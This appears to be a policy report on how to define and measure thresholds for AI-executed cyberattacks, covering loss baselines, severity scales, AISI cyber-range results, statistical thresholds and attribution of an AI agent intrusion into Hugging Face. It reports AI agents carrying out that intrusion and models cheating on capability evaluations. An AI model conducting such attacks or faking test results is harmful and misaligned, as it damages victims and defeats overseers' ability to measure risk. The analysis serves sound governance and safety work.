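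The $500 billion also leaves out stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations and, by the researchers' definitions, revenue that businesses lose while they are shut. But much of it, like much of the FBI's total, is irrelevant to the Beijing line because it is online fraud in which nobody breaks into a computer. UNICRI's *Tracking the unseen* (2026) cites an estimate that scams alone took more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. *‘What a fool I was’* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) gives estimates of more than $500 billion a year. If those are right, the total for all cybercrime must be well above $500 billion.

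Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats a larger prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025, which the publisher reached by applying a growth rate to an estimate of $3 trillion for 2015. That total includes lost productivity and reputational harm, but it is extrapolated from an old estimate rather than measured. The $500 billion figure is a better starting point for setting a threshold, though it should not be treated as accurate to within a few per cent.

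### Adding up small attacks

Suppose criminals use one model to carry out 10,000 attacks in a year, each costing its victim $200,000. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold in the California and New York laws. But none of the attacks would count under a single-incident rule, because each falls far short of $1 billion.

A draft of California's SB 53 might have covered this case. It counted damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and a gang's running the same attack 10,000 times could well count as a scheme. The final law counts only damage from a single incident. New York's amending bill does not define "incident" either, so lawyers could argue over whether one command that launches 10,000 agents creates one incident or 10,000.

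The Beijing line is more flexible, perhaps unintentionally. It refers to "cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses". Because both nouns are plural, a drafter could reasonably read it as covering total losses across multiple attacks.

Attacks with a common cause are the easiest to combine. The Cyber Monitoring Centre treated the attacks on Marks & Spencer and Co-op as a single event because they happened close together, used similar methods, and the same group claimed responsibility for both. A rule could combine attacks by the same operator, or attacks that exploit the same flaw within a few weeks. This would combine the gang's attacks, but not those of 10,000 unrelated criminals who each use the model once.

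An annual total for all AI-enabled attacks would include those criminals, but nobody could measure it well enough. An extra $2 billion is 0.4% of a $500 billion baseline, and the uncertainty in that baseline is hundreds of times larger than the increase. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a rise of only 20% in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year, yet they doubt that existing data would directly reveal increases caused by AI. They suggest a standing panel of experts to track a representative set of crimes and look for signs such as AI-written code in malicious software. The panel could warn governments that losses were rising, but its judgement would be weak grounds for penalising a particular company.

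Totaling losses separately for each model assigns them to someone who can act on them. But it requires investigators to identify the model behind thousands of small attacks, and it gives developers an incentive to replace their models often. A developer that released a new version every three months could spread $2 billion in annual losses over four versions, $500 million each, and stay below a $1 billion limit. To prevent this, the rule would have to count successive versions together.

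Widely used models are also more likely to cross a limit on total losses per model, even if their safeguards are better. A model with 100 million users and $2 billion in losses causes $20 of losses per user. One with a million users and $100 million in losses causes $100 per user, which suggests weaker safeguards, but only the first model crosses the limit. That is acceptable if the aim is to cap total harm, since harmless use by other people does not reduce victims' losses. A regulator judging whether a developer was careless should also consider losses per user.

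Some of the losses might have occurred without the model. If criminals would have carried out 8,000 of the 10,000 attacks anyway, the model added only $400 million in losses. Policy on releasing models should use the added losses, because a ban would not prevent the rest. The Beijing line, however, concerns attacks that an AI system itself executes, so an attack counts even if a human would otherwise have carried it out.

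A threshold set in dollars also disadvantages small economies. Ukraine's finance minister put the cost of NotPetya to the country at 0.5% of GDP, or about $560 million, which is well short of a $1 billion threshold. The same share of the American economy would be roughly $150 billion. An attack on a country with a national income of $2 billion would count as serious only if it cost half a year's income.

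A treaty could set the limit at $1 billion or 0.5% of the affected country's annual income, whichever is lower. The EU's reporting rule already uses a similar relative threshold for companies, set at 5% of turnover. The treaty would also need a minimum, perhaps $10 million, because 0.5% of a very small economy can be less than the cost of one ordinary ransomware attack. Large countries might object that their companies would face a ban over losses that would be minor in their own economies, but small countries would have little reason to sign a treaty without the percentage limit.

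## Deciding what counts as equivalent harm

Suppose an AI agent disables a city's emergency phone line for a day. Repairs cost $2 million, but 60 people die because help comes too late. A $1 billion financial threshold would not cover this attack, so the Beijing line would cover it only as "equivalent harm". A drafter can decide whether such harm is equivalent by converting it to money, setting a separate limit for each kind of harm, or listing systems whose disruption always counts.

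### Converting harm to money

Governments already put a value on preventing a death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They derive it from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's regularly updated *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). At that rate, $1 billion is equivalent to about 70 deaths.

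The main advantage of converting harms to dollars is that different harms can be added together. If an attack kills 40 people and destroys $600 million of property, the deaths add $568 million and the total is about $1.17 billion. The attack on the emergency line comes to $854 million, which would fall $146 million short of a $1 billion threshold.

These totals depend on moral choices, even though they look exact. The American figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has grown with prices and real incomes. At the 2012 figure, the attack that killed 40 people would total $964 million, below the threshold. People with higher incomes can pay more to avoid a risk, so a poorer country would usually arrive at a lower value. If that value were $3 million, the same attack there would total $720 million. A treaty could use one value for everyone, but the reason would be fairness rather than evidence of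 what people pay.

Age raises a similar problem. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value children's lives at twice the adult figure, but it returned to a single value in February 2026. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the economist Kip Viscusi's objection that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach. A treaty's drafters can expect even more disagreement than there has been among experts in this one country.

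### Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm

California's law sets separate limits of $1 billion in damage and 50 people killed or seriously injured. The attack on the emergency line would exceed the limit on deaths and injuries. Countries can agree on limits like these without agreeing on what a life is worth, and they can use different evidence for each limit.

The limits still imply a dollar value for each casualty. California's imply $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* pairs $1 billion with 100 to 1,000 deaths, which implies $1 million to $10 million per death.

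An attack can also do a lot of harm without reaching any single limit. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $600 million of property would reach 80% of California's limit on casualties and 60% of its limit on damage. A drafter could close this gap by adding the percentages, which gives 140%, and treating any total over 100% as serious. But this would again convert casualties into money, at $20 million each.

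Separate limits also invite arguments over categories, because each side would choose the category whose limit suited it. If an agent corrupts a blood bank's records and surgeons postpone operations, a lawyer could classify the harm as property damage, loss of service or injury to patients.

### Listing protected systems

The law of war already protects some things by category, including medical units and objects that civilians need to survive, as Nayak and colleagues note. Jiang takes the same approach in proposing to protect energy, finance and healthcare. When protection is by category, an assessor needs to establish only what the attack disrupted, and governments know in advance what they must not attack.

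Lists go out of date, however. One drawn up in 2015 would probably have left out the platforms that now distribute AI models. EU law more flexibly defines critical infrastructure as whatever is "necessary for the provision of an essential service", and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) repeats this definition. It stays current longer than a list, but it lets lawyers argue over what is essential, which a list is supposed to prevent.

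A list also ignores circumstances. Interface gives the example of a short power cut, which threatens many more lives in Kyiv in midwinter than in Rome in mild weather. Unless the list includes a minimum, five minutes without a hospital's booking page counts the same as a week without its emergency department.

A better clause would list services rather than organisations, set minimums for the number of people affected and the hours of disruption, and have the parties review the list every year or two. It would still need a separate threshold for deaths, because an attack on something not on the list can kill people.

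### What existing severity scales count

The US Cyber Incident Severity Schema rates incidents from 0 to 5. According to the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, level 5 includes incidents that pose "an imminent threat" to wide-scale critical infrastructure services or national government stability. An incident can therefore reach level 5 before any damage occurs. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Annexes* place this level alongside the worst grade of physical disaster, one that overwhelms every level of government.

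CISA also scores incidents from 0 to 100. The Cyber Policy Portal describes the score as a weighted average across several categories, including the effect on services, the effect on information and how easily the victim can recover. Low scores in some categories can therefore offset a very high one. Another category is the type of attacker, so the same outage could score differently depending on who caused it. The score makes sense for an agency deciding where to send help first, but it is a poor measure of harm.

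The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough to qualify, because the purpose is to make companies report incidents. Disruption, however, must be irreversible, which excludes a lot. Examples in the Commission's draft, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in medicine and hiring, include equipment that takes years to replace and records that nobody can restore. A three-day national blackout that left the equipment intact would probably not qualify unless someone died.

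In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee adopted guidelines for incidents involving generative AI services. These incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025). The guidelines have ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Severity depends on the importance of the AI service and data affected, the business losses and the harm to society, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The guidelines call for immediate reporting of incidents at level 3 and above, as Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* notes.

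Huld's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* describes the numerical thresholds in China's separate rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents. An incident reaches the top level if it meets any one of several criteria, which include direct losses above 100 million yuan (about $14 million), disruption to the daily services of more than 10 million people, and a leak of more than 100 million people's personal information. Huld's list does not include deaths. If these thresholds represented equal amounts of harm, disrupting one person's daily services would be equivalent to a loss of $1.40, and leaking one person's data to a loss of 14 cents. The thresholds make more sense as a way to decide when officials should pay attention.

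International lawyers use the "scale and effects" test to judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force, which the UN Charter generally prohibits between states. Under the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Code that makes a dam flood a town would clearly meet this test, because bombing the dam could cause the same flood. The phrase "scale and effects" comes from a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, which used it to distinguish armed attacks from minor border incidents.

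Purely financial harm is harder to compare with the damage from a bomb. The Dutch government said in 2019 that it could not rule out treating a cyber operation with a very serious economic impact as force, but that remains disputed. Nayak and colleagues note that the manual's experts also could not agree whether loss of function without physical damage is enough for an "attack", a separate term in the law of war. The scale and effects test is therefore too strict for the Beijing line, since even a multibillion-dollar theft might not meet it.

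The table applies the scales to three difficult cases.

| Scale | Two-day hospital outage | Secrets copied, nothing disrupted | Administrator-level access, no damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US severity schema and score | Counts, but one hospital would probably not reach the top level | Counts as an effect on information | Can reach the top level if the threat is imminent |
| EU AI Act | Counts if patients come to serious harm; the outage itself must be irreversible | Counts only if it seriously breaches fundamental rights | Does not count by itself |
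| China's AI service guidelines | Depends on business losses and harm to society | Depends on the importance of the data | Depends on the service and data reached |
| China's cybersecurity reporting rules | Top level if the hospital is critical infrastructure and its main functions stop for over 24 hours | Depends on the data's sensitivity and the number of people | No specific criterion |
| Scale and effects | Possibly, if people die or are injured | No | No |

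### A hospital outage that delays care

Suppose an agent locks a large hospital's computers for two days and ambulances have to go elsewhere. Doctors in the area treat 2,000 emergency patients during the outage, and 70 die. At the usual death rate of 3%, 60 deaths would be expected, so the best estimate is that the outage killed ten people, equivalent to $142 million at the American value of $14.2 million per death. But even without an outage, chance alone would produce 70 or more deaths about one time in ten.

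Even if the ten extra deaths are real, nobody can say which ten of the 70 patients would have lived without the attack. Each had about a 14% chance of being one of them. A rule that counts a death only if the attack probably caused it would therefore count none, unless medical records showed that it had probably killed particular patients. German prosecutors faced this difficulty in 2020, after a ransomware attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital forced an ambulance to go to another city. The patient died, but prosecutors could not establish that the delay had caused the death.

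Interface argues that deaths from delayed care should count even when they are difficult to trace, and that complexity does not relieve the attackers of responsibility. A threshold could reasonably use a statistical estimate of extra deaths, published with its range, although convicting someone of killing a particular patient requires stronger proof.

The rule could also count the lost care itself as harm. The Commission's draft treats a longer hospital stay as a possible form of serious harm to health. Hospitals record how long patients stay and which operations they postpone, so investigators could have those figures within weeks. But a cancelled operation may do little harm if another hospital performs it the next day.

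### Theft of secrets

If an AI agent copies the plans for a new fighter aircraft, the defence ministry that owns them still has them and can carry on working as before. Its loss is the advantage that a rival gains, not the $5 billion that the plans may have cost to develop. That advantage may not appear for ten years, and to prove the loss, the ministry might have to reveal what the agent copied and why it mattered.

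Interface gives the example of a state that steals the medical records of another country's leader. The theft is intrusive, but Interface doubts that it necessarily calls for a firm response. Publishing the health records of much of the population could be different, because it can frighten many people. How the thief uses the information may therefore matter more than the theft itself.

Counting every theft of important secrets as equivalent harm would include ordinary espionage, which states are unlikely to give up. A narrower rule could count the exposure of personal data above a high threshold, perhaps China's figure of 100 million people. Stealing passwords to a power grid's control systems also deserves stricter treatment than stealing aircraft plans, because the thief could use the passwords to cause a blackout the same day.

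### Access without damage

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as the Hugging Face intrusion.

One argument for treating near misses as crossing the threshold is that luck may determine whether an intrusion causes serious damage. Suppose agents break into 20 systems, each of which would cost $2 billion to lose, and one intrusion ends in that loss. If the intrusions were equally dangerous, each had an expected cost of $100 million. A rule that counts only actual damage would ignore 19 of the intrusions.

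Nayak and colleagues note that Volt Typhoon kept access to American infrastructure for at least five years without triggering any international mechanism. Interface considers it irresponsible in itself to gain such access to civilian infrastructure in order to disrupt it later. Some rules already cover potential harm. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires important organisations to report incidents that have caused or are "capable of causing" severe disruption to their services.

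One argument for requiring only a report is that damage that never happened is hard to estimate. An intruder with administrator-level access might do nothing or might destroy a company, so a government that wanted to penalise a foreign developer could always assume the worst. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls an event with actual harm an "AI incident" and one with only potential harm an "AI hazard".

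Penalties could also discourage companies from looking for intrusions. More than 100 organisations received notices about OpenAI's agents because the company searched its own logs. If each notice could count as crossing the threshold, the next company might decide not to search. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, developers report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

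Where penalties depend on harm, it is generally better to require companies to report near misses and to penalize only those that hide them. An exception makes sense when an agent gains enough control to shut down a listed service without breaking into anything else. If an agent could cut off a city's water with one command, for example, an assessor can describe the danger without much guessing.

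A capability threshold should count near misses, because an intrusion into a real company is direct evidence of what a model can do. A regulator could require tighter restrictions on OpenAI's research model because of the Hugging Face intrusion, without fining OpenAI for damage that did not occur.

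## Testing whether a model could cause such an attack

To apply a capability threshold, a regulator needs a test of what a model can do. Evaluators choose a task that stands in for the restricted ability, such as taking over a simulated company network. They switch off the safeguards that would make the model refuse, connect the model to the tools a human attacker would use, and limit how much computing power it can use. Because a model that fails once may succeed the next time, they repeat the task and compare the success rate with the threshold.

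A good score shows that the model has the ability under the test conditions, but a poor score is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test results as a lower bound, since better prompting, extra training or longer runs could bring out abilities that the testers missed.

Tests also quickly become too easy for new models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, uses capture-the-flag exercises at several levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on it in 2026, according to OpenAI. These exercises also test skills one at a time, while a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps together. To test whether a model can do this, evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated network on which an agent has to carry out a whole attack.

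### The companies' cyber thresholds

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, "High" and the more severe "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches "Critical" if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The second "Critical" criterion is close to the Beijing line but doesn't mention losses.

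Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a single threshold, which Anterola and colleagues quote. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. An evaluator can check OpenAI's thresholds mostly by observing what a model does, but has to forecast damage to apply Google's. The same model could therefore be above OpenAI's High threshold and below Google's.

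Anthropic had no cyber threshold when Anterola and colleagues published their study in July 2026. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic said that automating sophisticated, destructive attacks could pose serious risks, but left the threshold undecided. It dropped the category in version 3.0, from February 2026, but continued to test its models' cyber skills without committing to any particular response to the results.

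This made a difference in April 2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on AISI's range, but no formal step followed under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily, but it had not published a commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

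That evidence mainly supports the first route to Critical, finding and exploiting zero-days. It is less informative about whole attacks on well-defended organisations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the company that had supplied Anthropic's test environment, concluded that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible because a hardened browser is a different target from a hardened company. Neither firm specifies how much protection counts as hardened, so a legal threshold would have to specify the target.

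### AISI's 32-step network

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must reach a protected internal database and copy sensitive data from it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

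The usual limit is 100 million tokens per attempt. The table combines results from AISI, OpenAI, and Anterola and colleagues.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, with 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
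| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Tested spring 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | None reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | Not given | 7 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Sources disagree on some of these figures. OpenAI reports two completions for GPT-5.5, as do Anterola and colleagues, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three. Anterola and colleagues also list the older models' failures under a 100-million-token budget, but according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, only five of the 15 Opus 4.5 runs and five of the GPT-5.3 Codex runs had that budget.

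Mythos Preview's two rows show that a test result applies only to one version of a model, and a developer can improve a model without changing its name. If a rule required testing only when a new product came out, the improved version would not have to be tested.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is well behind the leading models, but it matters because Moonshot planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The first full completion by any model came only about three months before Kimi K3's release.

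The range is not publicly available, and Anterola and colleagues note that their results have not yet been independently replicated. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers an open set of ranges that other researchers can run. Its June 2026 results support a more cautious conclusion. Leading systems completed a fair share of realistic tasks but were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

### How the computing budget changes the result

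AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The improvement was roughly log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount of progress. On that trend, a model that averaged 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million would average 22 with a billion.

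The trend can break if a model reaches a step it can't do. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that such a stall could come from a lack of hacking skill or from trouble keeping a long plan going.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85. At the same price, a billion-token attempt would cost about $850, a trivial sum for a gang seeking a ransom in the millions. A threshold has to state a token budget so that test results can be compared, but attackers have no reason to stay within it.

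### What happens when the network has defences

The Last Ones has no defenders, does not penalize the agent for setting off alarms, and has a built-in path to the end. AISI wrote in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. It had announced no results from such a range by November 2026.

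The closest evidence comes from Doing Life, a 23-step range with antivirus software on every machine and older, weaker network protocols switched off. AISI considers it about as difficult overall as The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts but never finished Doing Life. It reached step 21 in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 reached that step once.

This is only weak evidence that ordinary security measures help, because the two ranges also differ in other ways and GPT-5.6 Sol came within two steps of the end. Testing against antivirus software also doesn't show what a human team would do. A person who noticed the agent at step 5 could disconnect the machine it was using, and the agent couldn't undo that by using more tokens.

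### A rule that one success always triggers

Anterola and colleagues propose the same minimum threshold for all developers, based on The Last Ones. Each model would be tested with a budget of 100 million tokens, fixed software around the model and a number of trials announced in advance. It would need stronger safeguards once its rate of full completions is distinguishable from zero. They also propose higher thresholds for finding unknown flaws and for attacking hardened targets.

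They chose zero because any other figure, such as 5%, would need justifying, while the first full completions marked a clear change in what models could do. They also wanted to keep one chance result from deciding the outcome, so the rule applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero.

They use the Clopper–Pearson method, which works with small numbers of trials. The lower end of a 95% interval is the true rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would happen 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which a result no better than the observed one would happen 2.5% of the time. For ten attempts, the intervals are:

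| Successes in 10 | Lower end | Upper end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 30.8% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 44.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 26.2% | 87.8% |

The intervals for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview overlap a lot. If the two models were equally capable and had eight successes between them, a split at least as uneven as two and six would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

The lower end of the confidence interval is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once, however many times it fails, because a model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed. For one success in n attempts, the lower end is 1 − 0.975^(1/n), which is 0.25% for ten attempts and about 0.0025% for a thousand. With no successes, the lower end is always zero. The rule is therefore the same as requiring at least one success, and using a confidence interval does not prevent a single lucky run from meeting it.

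It doesn't protect against a false success either. AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of AISI's samples. A single faked completion that nobody noticed would put a model over the threshold, so evaluators would need to read the transcript of every success before counting it.

The opposite mistake, judging a capable model incapable, is more dangerous. Anterola and colleagues list the completion rate of models with no successes in ten attempts as below 5%, but the confidence interval runs up to 30.8%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time fails all ten attempts about 60% of the time. With only five attempts, it would fail all of them 77% of the time, which gives a developer a reason to announce few trials.

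To rule out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 59 failures in 59 trials. The chance that a model with a 5% rate fails every time is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. With 58 trials it is 5.1%, just too high. (This is a one-sided test. Getting the upper end of the two-sided interval in the table below 5% would take 72 straight failures.)

At $85 an attempt, 59 trials cost about $5,000. Newer models may cost more to run, but the trials would still cost very little compared with developing the model, so a regulator could reasonably require them. The rule could then treat a model as over the limit until its developer has ruled out a 5% success rate.

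A regulator could instead wait for proof that the rate is above 5%. With ten trials and the same intervals, that would take three successes, because the lower end of the interval is 2.5% with two successes and 6.7% with three. GPT-5.5 would then be over the limit by AISI's count of its completions but under it by OpenAI's.

### Turning a test score into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues also estimate how much damage a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. They divide cybercrime into ten types of attack and calculate the expected harm from each by multiplying the number of attempts a year (N) by the chance of success (P) and the average loss (h). The harm AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it.

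In the actual calculation, they count only extra attempts that AI makes possible. Four of the ten types show how it works:

| Type of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Added harm a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
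| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | About $7 million |

All ten types total $67.9 billion a year. To keep added harm under $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of its level under public access. Exposure here means the harm that can still get through, not the number of users. Turning away 98.5% of customers would achieve little if the criminals were among the rest, so the study treats user vetting as something to measure.

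The 60% in the ransomware row is Mythos Preview's score on The Last Ones. The study uses this score for only two of the ten types, which together contribute $18 billion. With GPT-5.5's score of 20%, the total falls to $55.9 billion. If a model failed every attempt on the range, the total would still be $49.9 billion, about 50 times the $1 billion limit. The range result therefore barely affects the conclusion that drastic restrictions are needed. To their credit, Anterola and colleagues say that their proposed threshold does not depend on the dollar figures.

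### Which inputs are guesses

The starting point, $500 billion in cybercrime a year, comes from the estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues. Nearly everything else is the authors' own judgement:

- They divided the $500 billion among the ten types by choosing numbers of attempts, success rates and losses that add up to it.
- They chose how many extra attempts AI would cause, from 2% more for attacks on infrastructure to 20% more for phishing.
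- They chose the success rates for the eight types that don't use the range score.
- They chose how much each form of release would reduce or increase exposure. Open weights, for example, count as twice the exposure of public access.

The starting estimate of cybercrime's annual cost alone can change the answer substantially. If the cost is $100 billion, the low end of the range, the added harm is $13.6 billion. The developer then has to cut exposure to about 7%, or to about 0.7% if the cost is $1 trillion.

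The model also omits two effects, one that would lower the estimate and one that would raise it. The first is AI that helps defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from the simpler, high-volume attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The second is AI that makes existing attackers more successful. If AI raised the success rate of the 50,000 ransomware attempts that large companies already face from 50% to 60%, 5,000 more attempts would succeed, adding $20 billion in harm.

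The study gives two estimates of the same success rate. The range score is 60%, but multiplying the chances of passing each stage of an attack on a large company gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the difference. With the lower figure, the two types that use the range score would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

Unrestricted public access still fails the test under the study's assumptions, because the total stays far above $1 billion in every variation tried. The 1.5% figure is much more sensitive to changes in those assumptions, so a regulator should not put it into a licence.

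### An annual total and a single-incident limit

The study compares the single-incident limit in the California and New York laws with a year's losses from millions of incidents, and acknowledges that the two do not match. Its figure of $19.2 billion for extra phishing consists of about 1.9 million losses of $10,000 each.

Conversely, a developer could meet the annual target by reducing phishing and leave the chance of a multibillion-dollar disaster unchanged. Only two of the ten types, disruption of infrastructure and compromise on a national scale, cost more than $1 billion per success on average. Together they add about $10 million a year to the expected total, because the study assumes that AI-enabled attempts at them almost never succeed.

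Drafters who want to prevent disasters should therefore limit the yearly probability of an incident above $1 billion. A limit of one in 1,000, for instance, would be stricter than the study's guess for infrastructure attacks, which works out to roughly one success every 400 years. If drafters care about total losses, they can use an annual figure, but they have to justify it separately rather than take it from a law about single incidents.

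### From a range score to real losses

AISI concludes that a model able to complete The Last Ones can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if someone has given it access and told it to attack. This is useful evidence for a capability threshold, but it does not show how often criminals would get that access, how many real networks are that weak, or how much a break-in would cost.

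Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time once it is inside a network like the range. If criminals get inside 5% of the companies they try, and 20% of those networks are as weak as the range, the agent succeeds in 0.6% of attempts on real companies, even if it never succeeds against stronger networks. Using 0.6% in the study's ransomware row reduces the estimated added harm from $12 billion to $120 million. The 5% and 20% are invented, but converting a range score into a loss estimate requires figures like these.

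A low score doesn't guarantee low losses either. The range measures one long and difficult kind of attack, while much of the estimated damage comes from fraud that needs far less skill. It also tests agents in separate runs, whereas hundreds of agents worked together in the Hugging Face intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models behind that intrusion, even though it could not finish Doing Life in ten attempts. The other model carried out most of the intrusion, so the comparison is imprecise, but a regulator looking only at range scores would not have expected the attack.

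Range scores are most useful for comparing models under identical conditions and deciding which ones to examine more closely. To estimate losses, regulators also need records of real attacks. Anterola and colleagues suggest replacing their own guesses with data from victim surveys, insurance claims, ransom payments and the incident reports that newer laws require. Those records would help most if they included failed attempts, which are needed to calculate a real-world success rate and compare it with the one from the range.

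## Tracing an attack to a model and its operator

Regulators who want to compare test scores with real attacks have to know which model carried out each attack and who was running it. This work, technical attribution, has five steps:

1. Preserve the victim's records before anyone deletes or overwrites them.
2. Establish that an AI agent carried out the attack, rather than a person or an ordinary program.
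3. Identify the model.
4. Find the account or machine that ran the agent.
5. Identify the person or organisation behind it.

Uncertainty accumulates with each step. An investigator who is 90% sure of each of the last four steps, given the ones before it, is only about 66% sure of the whole chain (0.9^4). Some cases need fewer steps, because investigators can identify a thief without knowing which model the thief used.

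The Hugging Face intrusion is the best-documented example, because the victim and the developer both published what they found.

### Preserving the victim's records

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to its technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The records run from 9 July, two days before the agents got into the company's production servers, to 13 July, when it cut them off. They include the earlier days because the agents were working from a code-testing service run by a cloud company's customer, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from there while stopping the intrusion. It then matched those logs with its own.

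Two sets of records on different systems are better evidence than one, because an intruder would have to falsify both consistently. But a victim may need help from the police or the hosting company to get the second set, because many countries forbid victims from entering other people's machines, even to collect evidence.

The agents had encrypted many of their commands. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises organisations to test their analysis tools on real attack material before they need the tools.

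To stop an attack, responders have to close accounts and rebuild machines quickly, and both steps can destroy evidence. OpenAI's responders copied the agents' files from an outside storage account before removing them, and those files later connected the two investigations.

Timestamps are weaker evidence. Drawing on Hugging Face's report, Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the first recovered command with full control of the borrowed machine at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates its first confirmed full control of that machine to 11:34, more than seven hours later. The attribution doesn't depend on this discrepancy, but an investigator with only the timestamps might have inferred two intruders.

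### Signs of an AI agent, and decoys that look for them

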